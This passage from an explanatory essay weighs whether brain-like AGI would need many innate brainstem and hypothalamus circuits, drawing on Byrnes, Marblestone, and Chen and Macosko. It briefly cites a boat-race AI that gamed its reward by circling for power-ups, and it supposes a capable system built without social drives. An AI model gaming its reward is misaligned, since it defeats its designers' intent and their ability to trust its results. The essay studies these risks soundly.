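The number of cell types is also an imperfect measure of how much steering a region does. The thalamus is among the regions with diverse cell types, although Byrnes regards it largely as part of the cortex's learning machinery. The retina has dozens of cell types in precise circuits, yet cameras provide good enough input for machine vision without copying them. The atlas data are independent of Byrnes, but he influenced their interpretation. Chen and Macosko credit him with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and helping with the writing.

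The chess program AlphaZero suggests that a reward function can be very simple. It developed superhuman strategies from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. But it had two advantages that a learner in the wider world lacks. It played against itself, so its opponent was always about as good as it was, and every game ended with a clear result. AlphaZero shows that complex skill doesn't require a complex reward, but general intelligence might still require one.

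Comparisons between species suggest that intelligence comes from the learning system. Byrnes notes that the telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. These figures may help explain why humans are more intelligent than frogs, but they cannot show how much of the brainstem and hypothalamus a learner could do without. All four species have both structures, which could be essential even if they don't explain the differences in intelligence.

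Most of the diversity among innate cell types is probably irrelevant to capability, but the rest could still be a problem. Suppose there are 3,000 innate cell types and 1% of them each provide one signal that a cortex needs. The builder would have to supply 30 signals. If each signal had five plausible designs, and each correct choice improved the system a little, the builder could find them all in about 150 trials. If nothing worked until all 30 were right, there would be nearly 10^21 combinations to try, and copying the brain might be the only practical method.

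The animal evidence mostly suggests that abilities decline gradually as innate signals are lost. Chicks that lost their preference for hens still imprinted, and marmosets with pulvinar damage could still reach for things, though clumsily. But these animals lost one signal and kept nearly all the others. Removing many signals at once could be far more damaging, as it was for monkeys that lost both the colliculus and the frontal eye field.

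### What an engineer could use instead

The prospects for replacing innate signals differ between the four jobs of scaffolding.

| Job | Possible substitute | What might still have to come from neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting input | Chosen recordings, or a detector that aims a camera | What a learner must encounter early, and in what order |
| Teaching signals | Labels and designed rewards | Which events to reward, and which parts of the learner should receive each signal |
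| Gating plasticity | A learning-rate schedule, plus a rule for events that need larger updates | When sensitive periods begin and end, and what triggers the brain's own signals |
| Activity before birth | Built-in maps, simulated waves, or a robot that moves one joint at a time | Anything that the activity provides besides these maps |

Selecting input is probably the easiest job to replace, since a builder can collect any amount of video and speech. But recordings don't respond to what the learner does, and a brain-like system might need to act in order to learn. Byrnes doubts that it would need a body. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he mentions the poet Christopher Nolan, who was quadriplegic all his life, and suggests that being able to call up a book and open it at a chosen passage might be the right kind of action.

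Writing a reward function is easy, but choosing the right rewards is hard. Chen and Macosko describe an AI that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to circle endlessly, because collecting power-ups earned a higher score. A builder who sees such a mistake can correct it. A missing reward is harder to notice, because if a learner never becomes interested in other people's plans, the builder may blame its learning algorithm.

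The brain's settings for plasticity may be complicated, because the human cortex has about 180 distinguishable areas and each could learn at its own rate and on its own timetable. Byrnes argues in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* that engineers could copy many of these settings from the neuroscience literature. He adds that infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage, so intelligence can't depend on every detail. Engineers could also search for settings automatically, as they often do for artificial networks, though each trial might take a lot of computation if the effects appeared only after long training.

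### Knowing what a circuit does without knowing its wiring

A builder who needs to replace a circuit has to know what it does, which can be much easier than knowing how it works. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020), Byrnes gives the example of about 30 neurons that produce rhythmic movements in a crustacean's stomach. Researchers have a complete map of the neurons' connections and have studied them for decades, but still cannot fully explain how they produce the rhythm. Yet a programmer could produce a rhythm with a single line of code.

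The example works because the circuit's purpose is obvious. Byrnes is less confident that circuits in the brainstem and hypothalamus have such clear purposes. He imagines an instinct that helped our ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in another 499. Evolution would keep it, but there might be no simple description of what it computes or why. This matters less for the required ingredients than for the other drives, such as compassion. A builder can check whether a substitute for a required ingredient makes the system more capable, but has no such test for whether a substitute for compassion captures everything that matters about it.

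Byrnes expects wiring maps to help researchers understand innate drives more than the cortex. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he argues that a map of the cortex would mainly show what one animal had learned, and only indirectly how it learned. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, much of the wiring is innate. Researchers would still need experiments to find out what each circuit does.

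Marblestone told Patel that, according to a report from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, the first complete map of a mouse brain would cost several billion dollars. The research organisation E11 Bio is trying to reduce the cost to tens of millions. A human brain is about a thousand times larger, so Marblestone proposes mapping only its Steering Subsystem, along with the whole brains of several mammals that have different social instincts. A builder whose AGI needed only innate curiosity and a speech detector would have little reason to wait for these maps.

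### Language models as a counterexample

Language models have no brainstem, and nothing made them turn towards faces, but they have learned language and much else. As of December 2026, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If they can do this without innate circuits, a copy of the cortex might not need many either.

The usual reply is that language models depend on people. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, discusses Rich Sutton's claim that general methods with a lot of computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, and asks whose knowledge language models are using. People wrote the models' training text, and innate drives had influenced what those people noticed and cared about since birth. People also rate the models' answers and design the mathematics problems and software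 tests that provide rewards. Groups of humans invented language, but Byrnes argues that even billions of language models could not do so over thousands of years if their training data contained none.

This reply is right about where the models' abilities came from, so the models are poor evidence that intelligence could have arisen without innate guidance. But the text already exists, and if it contains enough of what innate guidance produced in humans, a builder does not need to understand the circuits behind it. Marblestone accepted much of this when he told Patel that, depending on its starting point, a system can learn language without the eye contact and other social signals that children use.

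The text seems to matter much more than the human ratings. Chen and Macosko note that training on ratings makes models more useful and safer in people's judgement but often lowers their scores on other tests. Much of the ability must therefore have been there before that training. People have to design the tests used to reward correct proofs and working programs, but those rewards don't depend on any obvious copy of a human social drive.

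It is less clear that a copy of the cortex could use text in the same way. A language model learns to predict what a person would write next, and then writes its prediction. A person who predicts what someone else will say does not automatically say it, because people need a reason to act. Byrnes says that the game-playing program MuZero would act at random forever if its reward were always zero. On this view, human text could replace much of the guidance about what to learn, but a brain-like system would still need rewards to give it reasons to act. A builder could make the system act out its predictions instead, but that would make it less like a brain and more like a language model.

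Byrnes also argues that because language models learn by imitation, they cannot discover things far beyond existing human knowledge, as human societies can. But models also learn from rewards for correct proofs and working programs, so imitation need not set the limit. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) argues more narrowly that imitating people does not teach a model to keep learning for years as they do. Byrnes thinks that if a language model could do this, the ability would come from the code that kept retraining it. That may be true, but a builder could write such code without knowing anything about the brainstem.

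Language models also train on far more words than any child hears, so children may need innate guidance to learn from so little. But such comparisons can mislead if they leave out earlier learning. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) points out that a teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent nearly two decades learning about the world. Innate guidance may have made those years more productive, or the cortex may have a better learning algorithm. The success of language models isn't evidence for either explanation over the other, but it shows that a builder with enough human data can achieve a great deal without knowing which is right.

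### Which discovery would come first

Byrnes hopes researchers will understand the hypothalamus and brainstem before they understand the cortex. Otherwise, people would have a powerful learning algorithm before they knew how to make it care about anyone. He says neuroscience is proceeding in the opposite order. Nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. When they study rewards, they mostly ask how a reward changes the learner, and seldom how the brain determines what is rewarding. Byrnes also thinks the cortex is easier to understand than the hypothalamus and brainstem.

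Copying the cortical algorithm before understanding social drives would be less worrying if the cortex needed many innate signals to learn. A finished copy would then be of little use until researchers had worked out many of the circuits in the brainstem and hypothalamus, which would delay brain-like AGI. While looking for teaching signals, they might also discover how social drives work, since the same structures contain both. In rodents, researchers have already found groups of hypothalamic cells that control parenting and others that control aggression.

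Even if brain-like AGI needed many innate circuits, its builders might not learn about human compassion. They might find engineered substitutes by trial and error and learn nothing about the brain. They might also rely on research in mice, but Byrnes suspects that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

Even if builders of brain-like AGI had to understand a long list of innate circuits, that would not delay other kinds of AI. Marblestone told Patel in December 2025 that his brain-mapping research would probably not matter much if AI transformed the world within a few years, though he thought it was more likely to take about ten. If another kind of AI became capable enough sooner, it might do much of the remaining neuroscience, and it could study either the cortex or the social drives first.

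If builders need to know only a little innate circuitry to make brain-like AGI, they could easily make it capable before they can give it human-like social instincts. Marblestone, summarising Byrnes's view for Patel, said that a system would need far less of the Steering Subsystem to become smart than to acquire human-like social instincts and ethics. Its builders could give it curiosity, a speech classifier and a reward for making money, and end up with a capable system that has no sympathy for anyone.

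Making a system attend to people would not be enough for compassion. A face detector signals a face's location to the rest of the brain, and that information is equally useful for cheating or comforting the person. Compassion also requires the brain to recognise that the other person is suffering, which usually depends on learned concepts, and to find that suffering unpleasant or its relief rewarding. The response may also depend on whether the person is a friend or an enemy.

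Researchers can find a detector and still have much to learn, as laughter illustrates. According to *Asterisk*, Byrnes thinks circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when an animal notices mild signs of danger but has other reasons to think it is safe. A scientist could learn exactly how the skin detects tickling and still not know this rule. Similarly, a builder could install a perfect face detector without learning what makes one person want another to be well.
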